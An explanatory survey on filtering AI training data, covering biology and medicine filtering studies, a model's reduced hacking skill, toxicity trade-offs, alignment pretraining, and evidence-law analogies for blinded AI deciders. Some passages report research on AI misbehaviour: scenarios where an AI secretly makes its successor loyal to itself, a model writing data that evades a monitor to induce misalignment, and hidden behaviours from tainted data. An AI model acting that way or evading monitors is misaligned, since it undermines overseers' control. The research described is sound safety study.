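Developers who filter out dangerous topics accept the resulting gaps in the model's knowledge to prevent misuse, which makes the exclusion extrinsic. The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor how people use the copies, recall them, or stop anyone from fine-tuning them. Training these models to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection, because a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo it.

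### Word lists and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether ignorance of biology related to biological threats would last longer than a trained refusal. They measured what models knew with a public set of expert-written questions, which are harmless in themselves but indicate whether a model knows the subject.

Their filter has two stages. In the first, a language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then searched every document in the training data and passed those that contained fewer than two of the terms, which were about 92% of the total. This search is fast and takes little compute, but it can flag harmless documents, because a word such as "pathogen" appears in advice on washing salad as well as in dangerous research.

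In the second stage, a classifier scores each document that the word list flagged and removes those above a threshold. The classifier is a small language model that estimates how likely a document is to belong to the topic. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples, including threat-related papers, ordinary biology and general text. Running it took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

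O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on another 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. For the filtered models, they used only the word list to filter the general text and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the total. In the second phase, they compared two filters. The strong filter again used only the word list and removed 9.36% of documents. The weak filter added the classifier and removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared almost half of the documents that the word list had flagged. The researchers knew the word list would remove harmless text and preferred that to missing dangerous text.

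Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained from scratch. The filtered models were trained on some documents twice, so that the total amount of training text matched the unfiltered model's. Any difference between the models should therefore come from the content of the text rather than the amount.

### What the filtered models could and couldn't do

The researchers first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. They dropped questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that measures how probable the model finds each answer, without ever showing it the options together.

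On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations whenever it processes text on the forbidden topic. Filtering had no noticeable effect on tests of common sense, reading, or general knowledge outside biology.

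The two methods failed in different places:

| Test | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Stayed ignorant | Soon recovered the topic |
| Fine-tuning on the topic | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Recovered the topic much sooner |
| A passage containing the answer, placed in the prompt | Answered well | Resisted answering |
| Fine-tuning on the topic, then a passage in the prompt | Answered well | Answered well |

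The first row supports the suspicion that fine-tuning a model not to use certain knowledge leaves that knowledge in its parameters. Encyclopedia articles on other subjects can't have taught the circuit-broken models about biological threats, so those models must have kept the knowledge, while the filtered models had none to recover.

Retraining a filtered model means teaching it the subject. In their longest attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 305 million tokens about the topic, which took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. They acknowledge that this isn't much computation, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good text would be harder to obtain, since the research collection and its questions cost over $200,000 to make. But nobody has measured how much less effective an attack is with cheaper text.

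The third row matters most for decision-making because it shows that the filtered models could still read a scientific text and draw an answer from it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the models could answer them when the summary was in the prompt. Jurors chosen for their ignorance of a subject can likewise learn about it from an expert witness.

This can be a weakness or an advantage. An open-weight model with a search tool can look up the missing information, although a person could use the same tool without the model. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could give only trusted users a version connected to a database of the filtered material, which would restore some of the case-by-case control that filtering takes away. But a short passage can supply a fact more easily than years of background knowledge, and these questions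 were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the summary.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models falsehoods about the topic. They had another AI rewrite the collection with errors and mixed the result into the later stage of training. This was no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough vocabulary to guess well.

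### Removing passages instead of documents

If a 100,000-word travel memoir includes 500 words on treating malaria, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the memoir, which lets the model learn some medicine, or discard 99,500 words unrelated to medicine. Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in the English web pages it was trained on.

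In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject.

In ordinary pretraining, the developer raises the probability of the tokens that actually come next by reducing the model's loss, which is

−Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

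where x_t is the token at position t and the sum covers every token in the text. Rathi and Radford tried two changes:

- **Loss masking** leaves medical tokens out of the sum. The model still reads them as context for later words, but training never rewards it for predicting them.
- **Removal** also replaces each medical token with a marker for hidden text, so the model can't read it either.

Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the medical words it reads. Removing those words prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

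To compare filtering tokens with filtering whole documents, the researchers trained models of 521 million parameters on data with between 3% and 50% of all tokens filtered out. For any given loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

### Labelling millions of words

Filtering by token requires a label for every token, and people can't read a whole training set. Rathi and Radford built the labels in four steps:

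1. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations down into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. AI models described the features and sorted the descriptions, which left about 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features unusually strongly.
3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. This catches the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
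4. They used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much cheaper classifier, and ran that over the pretraining data.

The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" can be a medical or a computing term depending on context. Its output still differed from the original labels on about 11% of tokens, and the original labels themselves contained mistakes.

When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text, but this also makes the model worse at everything else. The labels used to train the classifier don't have to be very fine-grained, since classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at picking out tokens.

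### Larger models lost more

Rathi and Radford trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the damage from filtering by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match the largest model trained with token removal, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computation that model received. To match the largest model trained with document filtering, it would need about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

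The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology, the nearest permitted subject, and had no effect on subjects further away. In open-ended answers to health questions, it made correct responses at least ten times less common. Some answers were fluent but false, such as one model's reply that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

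The researchers then fine-tuned the models on medical text to measure how much text it took to restore the lost ability. They compared filtering with RMU, a method that, like circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's representations of a topic. At the largest model size, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, while loss masking took 3 times as much and token removal 13 times as much. Larger filtered models had a greater deficit at first, but larger models regained the subject with less text relative to their original training, whichever method the researchers had used. As model size increased, RMU's resistance to retraining fell faster than that of filtering.

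Most of the effect of filtering appears early in training. Rathi and Radford conclude that a developer could add a topic back fairly cheaply, without training from scratch, and offer the complete model to trusted users and the filtered one to the public. The same retraining would be expensive for someone attacking the public version.

### Can an ignorant model recognise the topic?

A doctor who knows nothing about a rare disease can still recognise a question about it and send the patient elsewhere. A filtered model needs a similar ability, or it will make up answers like the one about dry lips. Learning to avoid a subject might seem to require learning the subject first.

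Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, models trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while those trained with loss masking refused slightly less often. Token removal didn't noticeably increase refusals of ordinary questions, but the model trained on filtered documents refused them almost as often as health questions.

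The researchers suggest that a model trained with token removal only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a familiar word is dangerous in context. In a further test that supports this, the filtered models' activations distinguished medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model's did, but distinguished neurology from infectious disease less well. A developer could therefore teach such a model to say that it can't help with medicine, but it would be harder to teach it to refuse questions about one branch and refer questions about another to a specialist.

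### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing material on cyberattacks from its training. Moonshot also trained a version without the removal, which is rare for a commercial model, and compared the two on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

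| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and removing the material lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain. That fraction slightly understates the effect, because scores have little room to rise near 100%. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Measured in log odds, it cancelled a little over a quarter of the gain, so the model kept most of its new ability by either measure.

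According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot hadn't set out to teach its model to hack. It traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

One explanation is that the model learned the skill from the remaining data. Attacking a program requires understanding what the code does, thinking of inputs its author overlooked, and testing until something works. Programmers do much the same when they look for bugs in their own code. A model that gets better at programming could therefore get better at hacking without training on any text about attacks.

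But K3.1 Pro may not have needed to relearn much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, so it inherited whatever K3 had learned in pretraining. K3 already knew something about cyberattacks. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that in tests run with Britain's AI Security Institute, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Practice on long programming tasks might have helped K3.1 Pro use this older knowledge better. The filter may also have missed some security material.

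Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations because it shows only what the later security material added. To find out how much hacking skill comes from programming alone, a developer would have to remove the security material before pretraining a new model, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology.

The biology and medicine results suggest that related knowledge can't always make up for a filtered topic. Rathi and Radford's models kept nearly all their biology knowledge and still did no better than guessing on medical exams. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Knowing which drug treats a disease fits that description, but skill at finding flaws in software probably doesn't.

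Maier explains that Moonshot only wanted to avoid making the most capable hacking model that anyone could download. The removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points to 81%, which was enough to move it from above to below a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% on the same test. A model that solves 81% of the tasks is still capable at hacking.

### Facts that no document states

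Even after a filter removes every statement of a fact, the remaining documents may contain enough information for someone to work it out. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models work out such facts during training, without anyone asking them to reason about them.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places with invented names. A typical statement gave the distance between Sydney and "City 50337", the invented name for Paris, as 16,900 kilometres. One such distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another city, usually narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third determines which point is correct. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement would reveal much, and added small errors to the distances.

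After training the models on about 5,000 statements per place, the researchers asked them which city each name stood for. The models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose a common food of the unknown city from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%. None of these questions appeared in the training documents, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

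In another experiment, each piece of evidence was much weaker. The models trained on single flips of coins, some of which landed heads 70% of the time and others 80%. Heads favours the 80% coin with a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and tails favours the 70% coin with a ratio of 1.5. One flip is very weak evidence, but 80 heads and 20 tails together favour the 80% coin with a ratio of about 13. The models' answers about the probabilities weren't very accurate, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave a higher probability to the coin being an 80% coin than those trained on the 70% coin did. From that difference, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

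A filter that checks documents one at a time would pass all of those flips, because each is harmless alone and the information exists only in the collection. The same problem arises when a court removes a fact from a case file and jurors infer it from the rest, but a training set contains far more material to combine.

GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the same documents in its prompt instead of training it on them, and it essentially failed the city and coin tasks. But the researchers didn't let it reason step by step, and they had chosen tasks that suited training. A current model that can reason at length might identify Paris from three distances in its prompt.

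Treutlein and colleagues didn't think the models of 2024 could piece together dangerous knowledge this way. Results varied a lot between runs, and performance was poor when the hidden pattern was complicated, such as a mixture of two unnamed mathematical functions. The training sets also consisted entirely of relevant clues in a uniform format, whereas a real filter would leave a few clues among billions of unrelated sentences. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

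*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training data to draw conclusions about examples they are given later. It also describes experiments in which models could identify the behaviour their developers had trained into them, even though nobody had told them about it.

The filtering experiments give some indirect evidence about how much of the missing information models reconstruct. O'Brien and colleagues' word list let through any document with fewer than two flagged terms, so their training data probably still contained many hints, but their models scored at chance on the version of the test that didn't show the options. If larger models were better at filling the gaps, filtering should have become less effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, but it became more effective.

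All of these models were small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest of them, and Rathi and Radford warn that a big enough model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. Apparently no one has published an experiment that removed every statement of a fact from a leading model's pretraining data, left the hints in place, and then asked the model for the fact. Until someone does, searching the training data can't establish that a model lacks a fact, so developers have to question the finished model and give it time to reason.

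## What blind spots and side effects does filtered training data create?

Years before anyone tried to filter biology or hacking out of training data, developers were filtering out insults and obscenities so that models wouldn't write them. But companies also use language models to find abuse in people's posts, and a model that has rarely read abuse may be worse at spotting it.

### Writing abuse and recognising it

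In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured both effects. They used a classifier to score documents in C4, a public collection of web pages, from 0 to 1 for how likely the text was to be insulting, obscene or threatening. They then removed the documents above a chosen score and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest.

The researchers measured toxic output by giving each model prompts that tend to provoke it and scoring the replies with the same classifier. They measured recognition by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples of offensive text and testing it on new examples. Every model had the same fine-tuning, so any differences should come from pretraining.

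| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in toxic output | Change in recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Any that contain a word on a list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| The least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter roughly halved toxic output and lowered recognition scores by about 5%. Most of that loss came from two sets of hate speech that people had written to fool automated detectors. Scores on those sets fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6, while scores on the other two sets fell by less than 2 points. Moderators also face text like this, because people who post abuse look for wording that will get through. The scores don't show whether the filtered models missed more hate speech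 or flagged it where there was none.

The loss doesn't seem to come from having less training text, because another filter, which kept text resembling books and Wikipedia, removed more than half of C4 and slightly improved toxicity recognition. Among the toxicity filters, the one that removed the documents that were least toxic produced the best recognition. Longpre and colleagues advise developers to protect a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and to curb its toxic output afterwards.

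### Whose writing a word list removes

The word list is a cruder filter than the classifier. It removes every document that contains a listed word, such as "porn" or "sex", and was originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude searches. Filtering with the list reduced the models' ability to recognize toxic text as much as removing documents that the classifier scored above 0.5, but it reduced toxic output less.

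In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined what the word list had removed from C4. The list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, probably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. When the researchers grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

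The filter was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a small sample the researchers read, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual. Several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

The researchers also used software to guess each document's dialect. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. The filter wasn't designed to consider race, but the listed words acted as proxies for it. One reason is that members of a group can use a word in a friendly way that would be insulting from an outsider.

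After filtering, 0.07% of the documents were classified as African American English. The removal rates imply that the share was about 0.11% beforehand, so the list removed a large part of an already small amount. The low share mostly reflects either how little of the dialect was in the original web pages or how much the dialect-detection software missed. That software was trained on tweets and may not recognise the dialect in longer documents.

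Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on filtered data to work poorly for the people whose writing was removed, though they didn't train models to measure this. For example, a moderation system that has rarely seen a word used in a friendly sense may keep deleting harmless posts by the group that uses it that way.

### Can toxic text make a model less toxic?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model trained on some toxic text can end up less toxic than one trained on none, as long as its developers train it further or adjust it afterwards.

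Their explanation starts from the idea that a language model represents many concepts as directions in its activations, as it does with race and sex. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so some directions have to overlap. On a flat sheet of paper, for example, two lines can cross at right angles, but a third line through the same point must lean towards one of them. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1, Li and colleagues define the concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

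max |v_i · v_j|, over all j other than i.

A value of 0 means the concept has its own direction, and a value of 1 means it shares one with another concept. Pushing a model away from an entangled concept also disturbs the concepts that overlap with it, so it is hard to suppress one without damaging the others.

Li and colleagues first trained a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, those patterns were more entangled than the rest, and adding more examples of them reduced the difference. They reasoned that a model trained on filtered data would represent toxicity poorly because the concept is rare in that data.

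To test this on language models, researchers trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. Simple classifiers could detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the activations of models trained with 4chan posts than from those of models trained without them.

The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly by steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it writes. The table shows how toxic the models' output was, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their loss on ordinary text, which rises if the treatment makes a model worse at predicting that text.

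| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it before detoxification, but less toxic after every detoxification method. Weak steering reduced its toxicity by two-thirds, compared with an eighth for the other model.

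Medium and strong steering also did more damage to the 4chan model, so it is fairer to compare the two models at similar loss. With medium steering, the 4chan model scored 8.2 for toxicity at a loss of 2.85. The other model needed strong steering to get down to 19.8, at a loss of 2.88. On a second test, which used the openings of texts likely to continue in a toxic way, the 4chan model lost its advantage at these settings, scoring 14.3 to the other model's 13.3. It still did better on that test with weak steering.

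Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers brought toxicity down to 27.5 for the 4chan model and 38.9 for the other model. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers left the two scores much closer, at 37.6 and 39.3. Steering benefited most when about 10% of the training data was 4chan text, and the benefit shrank above that share.

The models with 4chan in their training data were also trained on more text in total, and on more informal conversation. To show that the toxicity itself helped, researchers would have to compare them with a model trained on the same amount of added harmless forum chat. The untreated 4chan model is the most toxic in the table. A company that runs its own model can keep the steering on, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can turn it off.

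### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, seem to take the opposite view, since they want pretraining data to be safe from the start. They used classifiers to score web text for harm and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Attempts to make the model produce harmful output succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%, though it also refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

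But besides removing text, they had a language model rewrite harmful passages to explain the danger or the history, because deleting the passages would have left gaps in the trained model's knowledge. They turned the most harmful texts into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages during training. When the finished model writes, software steers it away from continuations that make the tag likely.

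The two approaches therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. The tag teaches a model to tell harmful text from harmless text, which is also why Li and colleagues trained on 4chan data. The approaches differ on whether the model should read abuse as people wrote it or only with a label or an explanation. Maini and colleagues' headline figure comes from all their methods combined, so it doesn't show that removal alone makes a model safe.

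Rewriting can lose information too. In one of Maini and colleagues' examples, a language model turned a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child. The published excerpt of the conversation leaves out the town and the year, and it describes people hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention.

Developers still commonly filter training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual and other harmful content from a new model's pretraining data before training the model further for safety.

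### An AI that knows little about people

Some safety researchers have proposed withholding information about people themselves, a much larger subject. Human values are hard to write down, so many plans for advanced AI would have the system learn them from what people say, do and approve of. In 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave reasons to be cautious about such plans in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use "human model" to mean a system's internal picture of what people want or how they think.

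The main safety argument for avoiding human models is that manipulating people takes knowledge of them. A system that knows what its operators hope and fear has much of what it would need to deceive them. One that has learned only physics and chemistry would have to learn much more before it could, say, trick a government into launching nuclear weapons. It might still design a better battery, which engineers could test without trusting the system.

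The most serious objection to keeping a system ignorant of people is that it limits oversight. If people train a system by inspecting its reasoning and correcting what they don't like, the system is likely to learn something about them. To keep it ignorant, a developer would have to give up this kind of supervision, which might make the system much safer than ignorance would.

Withholding information also limits what the system can do. The chemistry system could find a battery that holds more charge, but it couldn't predict that people would object to one that gives off poisonous gas unless someone had thought to specify this. It also couldn't detect when its report was likely to mislead a reader.

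Language models are a poor fit for the proposal because people wrote almost all the text these models learn from. Removing psychology textbooks would leave novels, advice columns and forum arguments, which also show how people persuade and deceive one another. To remove that information too, a developer would have to discard most of the training data, which would eliminate most of the reasons for building a language model.

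### Stories about misbehaving AI

A narrower proposal is to remove text about AI from training data. That text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. When a prompt describes a language model as an AI assistant, the model may predict that the assistant will behave like the AIs in that text.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on different data. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000, and replaced these documents, about 9% of the total, with repeats of other text. For two other models, they removed nothing and added documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the training data. The documents added for one model described AI systems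 behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and those for the other described them behaving well.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two actions to choose from. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. Some scenarios were drawn from articles and others from a textbook, and Tice and colleagues had based the added documents only on those from articles. The last column shows the results after the same fine-tuning turned each model into a chat assistant.

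| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Text about AI removed, then text about well-behaved AI added | 4% | 4% | 16% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices on the article questions by 14 percentage points, and adding good examples lowered it by 36. After fine-tuning, the reductions were 4 and 22 points, and doing both was no better than adding the examples alone.

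Tice and colleagues suggest that the added documents worked better because they didn't hide bad behaviour. They often described an AI that considers a harmful action, rejects it and explains why. The model trained without text about AI had hardly any examples of an AI making such a choice. On personality tests, its answers were closer to random, and it scored higher than the ordinary model on traits such as psychopathy. The researchers think it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

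Before fine-tuning, the model pretrained on extra text about badly behaved AI made the most bad choices, but afterwards it made fewer than the model pretrained on almost no text about AI. This resembles Li and colleagues' result with 4chan data, and Tice and colleagues similarly suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added such text only near the end of pretraining, the models still chose the bad option about 45% of the time after fine-tuning.

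The figures may exaggerate the benefit of filtering. A model that guesses will choose the bad option half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence of a tendency to misbehave. The ordinary model also had the strongest bias towards whichever option came first. Because the researchers asked every question in both orders, this bias would have pulled its score towards 50%, whatever it had learned about AI.

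Adding good examples also has limits. It lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Old novels rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI companion were much less effective than documents about the sort of situation in the test. The models were small, and choosing an answer on a test is much easier than behaving well through a long task. Tice and colleagues found that their method didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

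Tice and colleagues still see a use for removing some training data. Detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching, and adding good examples wouldn't remove that knowledge.

### What screening one item at a time misses

A typical filter examines each document or passage separately and removes the ones that look harmful. It can miss facts that a model pieces together from many harmless documents, as well as effects on how the model behaves.

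Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they call subliminal learning. A reviewer who read every item would find nothing to object to. This matters because developers now train many models partly on text that other models wrote.

Training data can also pass an automated check and still change a model's values. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which researchers asked a Claude model to write data that would get past a monitor similar to those the company uses and still make a small research model misaligned. It succeeded after enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, which could practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. The result therefore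 shows that such data can exist, but not how often it occurs by accident.

Mixing suspect data with clean data isn't a reliable fix either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that tainted data with no visible effect by itself can give a model a hidden behaviour once clean data is added. A developer who tested the tainted data alone would wrongly conclude it was safe, and inspecting the clean data would reveal nothing wrong.

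A filter that checks each document once can't revisit a decision when a later document changes the meaning of an earlier one, as a judge who rules on evidence item by item can. A stricter filter would remove more harmless text, as the word list did, and still wouldn't reliably catch documents that give no sign of their effect.

### Which omissions are harmless?

Removing something from training data is more likely to create a blind spot if the model will later have to recognise, judge or resist it. Beam's developers, for example, removed sensitive personal information from its training data. Losing a stranger's phone number does little harm, because an assistant seldom needs to know it. The assistant does need to recognise when a phone number is private so that it can avoid passing it on, but it can learn what phone numbers look like from businesses that publish theirs.

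A model can recognise a subject while knowing very little about it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse many medical questions without knowing medicine, apparently because the words were unfamiliar. Making a judgment takes more knowledge. A moderation system deciding whether a post is abusive has to tell a slur from a friendly use of the same word, so it needs to have seen examples of both.

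A model may need detailed knowledge of how a tactic works to resist it. For example, an assistant that reads its user's email will encounter messages from people trying to trick it into sending them money or passwords. If its developers had removed everything about fraud and persuasion from its training data to stop it from manipulating people, it would be easier to fool. It might also fail to notice when its own advice put unfair pressure on the user.

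Whether an omission is harmless or dangerous therefore depends on the model's job. Never having read hate speech barely affects a model that only translates repair manuals, but it deprives a model that moderates a forum of knowledge it needs. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know in advance which jobs customers will give it, so removing something narrow, such as the details of one monitoring technique, is easier to justify than removing a whole subject.

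## How can a decision-maker be blinded without losing what it needs to know?

Someone who withholds information from a single decision, unlike a developer who filters training data, can keep it available in case it is needed. In American jury trials, the judge rules on each disputed item of evidence, and the jury decides the case without the items the judge excludes. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 103, a side that wants to appeal an exclusion must make sure the judge knows what the item would have shown, and this goes into the trial record. An appeals court can then review what the jury did not see and order a new trial if excluding it was a serious mistake.

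### When one person does both jobs

In a bench trial, which has no jury, a judge who excludes a confession must then decide the case as if she had never read it. Wistrich and colleagues tested judges and found that they often failed to disregard settlement demands and privileged conversations. Many judges admit disputed evidence instead of trying to disregard it, often answering an objection with "I'll let it in and just give it the weight it deserves" (Wang, 2022, *Rethinking Evidentiary Rules in an Age of Bench Trials*).

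Bench trials are common, though how common depends on what counts as a trial. The federal courts count any contested hearing with evidence, and by that measure judges sitting alone held 71% of federal trials in 2019. If only trials that reach a verdict or final judgment count, juries decided 71% of federal civil trials in 2016. Wang argues that judges sitting alone still need rules of evidence, but different ones. Wang would keep most of the rules that serve extrinsic aims and add rules for how judges reason and explain their decisions.

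The AI equivalent of a bench trial is a single model that reads the whole file, decides which items shouldn't count, and gives its verdict in the same conversation, with the excluded items still in its context. To copy a jury trial, an operator would have a gatekeeper read the file, delete what the decider shouldn't see, and log each deletion with a reason. A second model with a fresh context would then decide from the edited file alone. If someone later challenged a deletion, the operator could restore the item and rerun the second model, which is much easier than holding a new trial.

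The gatekeeper could be a person, a model or, for simple deletions, ordinary software. In some forensic laboratories, a case manager already does this job, reading everything about the case and giving each examiner only what a particular test requires.

A gatekeeper who sees the whole file can also notice when deleting one item would make another misleading. In the earlier example of a witness who had seen the defendant's police photograph, the gatekeeper could remove the identification along with the photograph. The decider couldn't know the identification was misleading without knowing about the photograph.

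But the gatekeeper can make mistakes that the decider can't detect. When models rewrote questions for blinded copies of themselves, they often left in pronouns that revealed the person's sex. A gatekeeper could also favour one side by what it deletes, so it should follow written criteria and pass on the original text with gaps, which is safer than writing its own summary. In court, lawyers for both sides can object to a ruling, but often nobody does this for an AI's case file, so the operator would need to have people check a sample of the log.

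### Evidence law for debates between AIs

Some researchers hope to supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors, including ones the judge would have missed. Cullen O'Keefe (2020), in *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, pointed out that courts have long dealt with high-stakes arguments before fallible people, and that evidence law records which kinds of argument have caused trouble.

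O'Keefe suggested applying these rules either by training the debaters not to make certain kinds of argument or by having a mediator screen the arguments before the judge saw them. The mediator would leave a record of what it blocked, as a trial judge does, but there would be no record of an argument that a debater had learned never to raise.

One commenter thought the idea sensible but noted that evidence law deals with questions such as guilt, so its rules might not carry over to the subjects of AI debates. Another asked why the rules would have evolved towards truth, since legal systems have other goals and the people who wrote them could have been wrong about what misleads a jury. O'Keefe replied that finding the truth is the rules' stated purpose and explains most of them, and that courts interpret exceptions such as attorney-client privilege narrowly.

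The reply doesn't fully answer the second doubt. A rule meant to help find the truth can still rest on a mistaken belief about people, and Engel and colleagues couldn't find the bias that the rule against evidence of earlier convictions is supposed to prevent.

A judge's errors matter more in a debate than in most settings because the debaters will look for them. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* compares debate to an efficient market that supplies whatever buyers want, even if they are wrong about what is good for them. A skilled debater will use a false argument if it is more persuasive than a true one. Debaters who train against the mediator will likewise learn what it lets through.

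### AI judges and the better advocate

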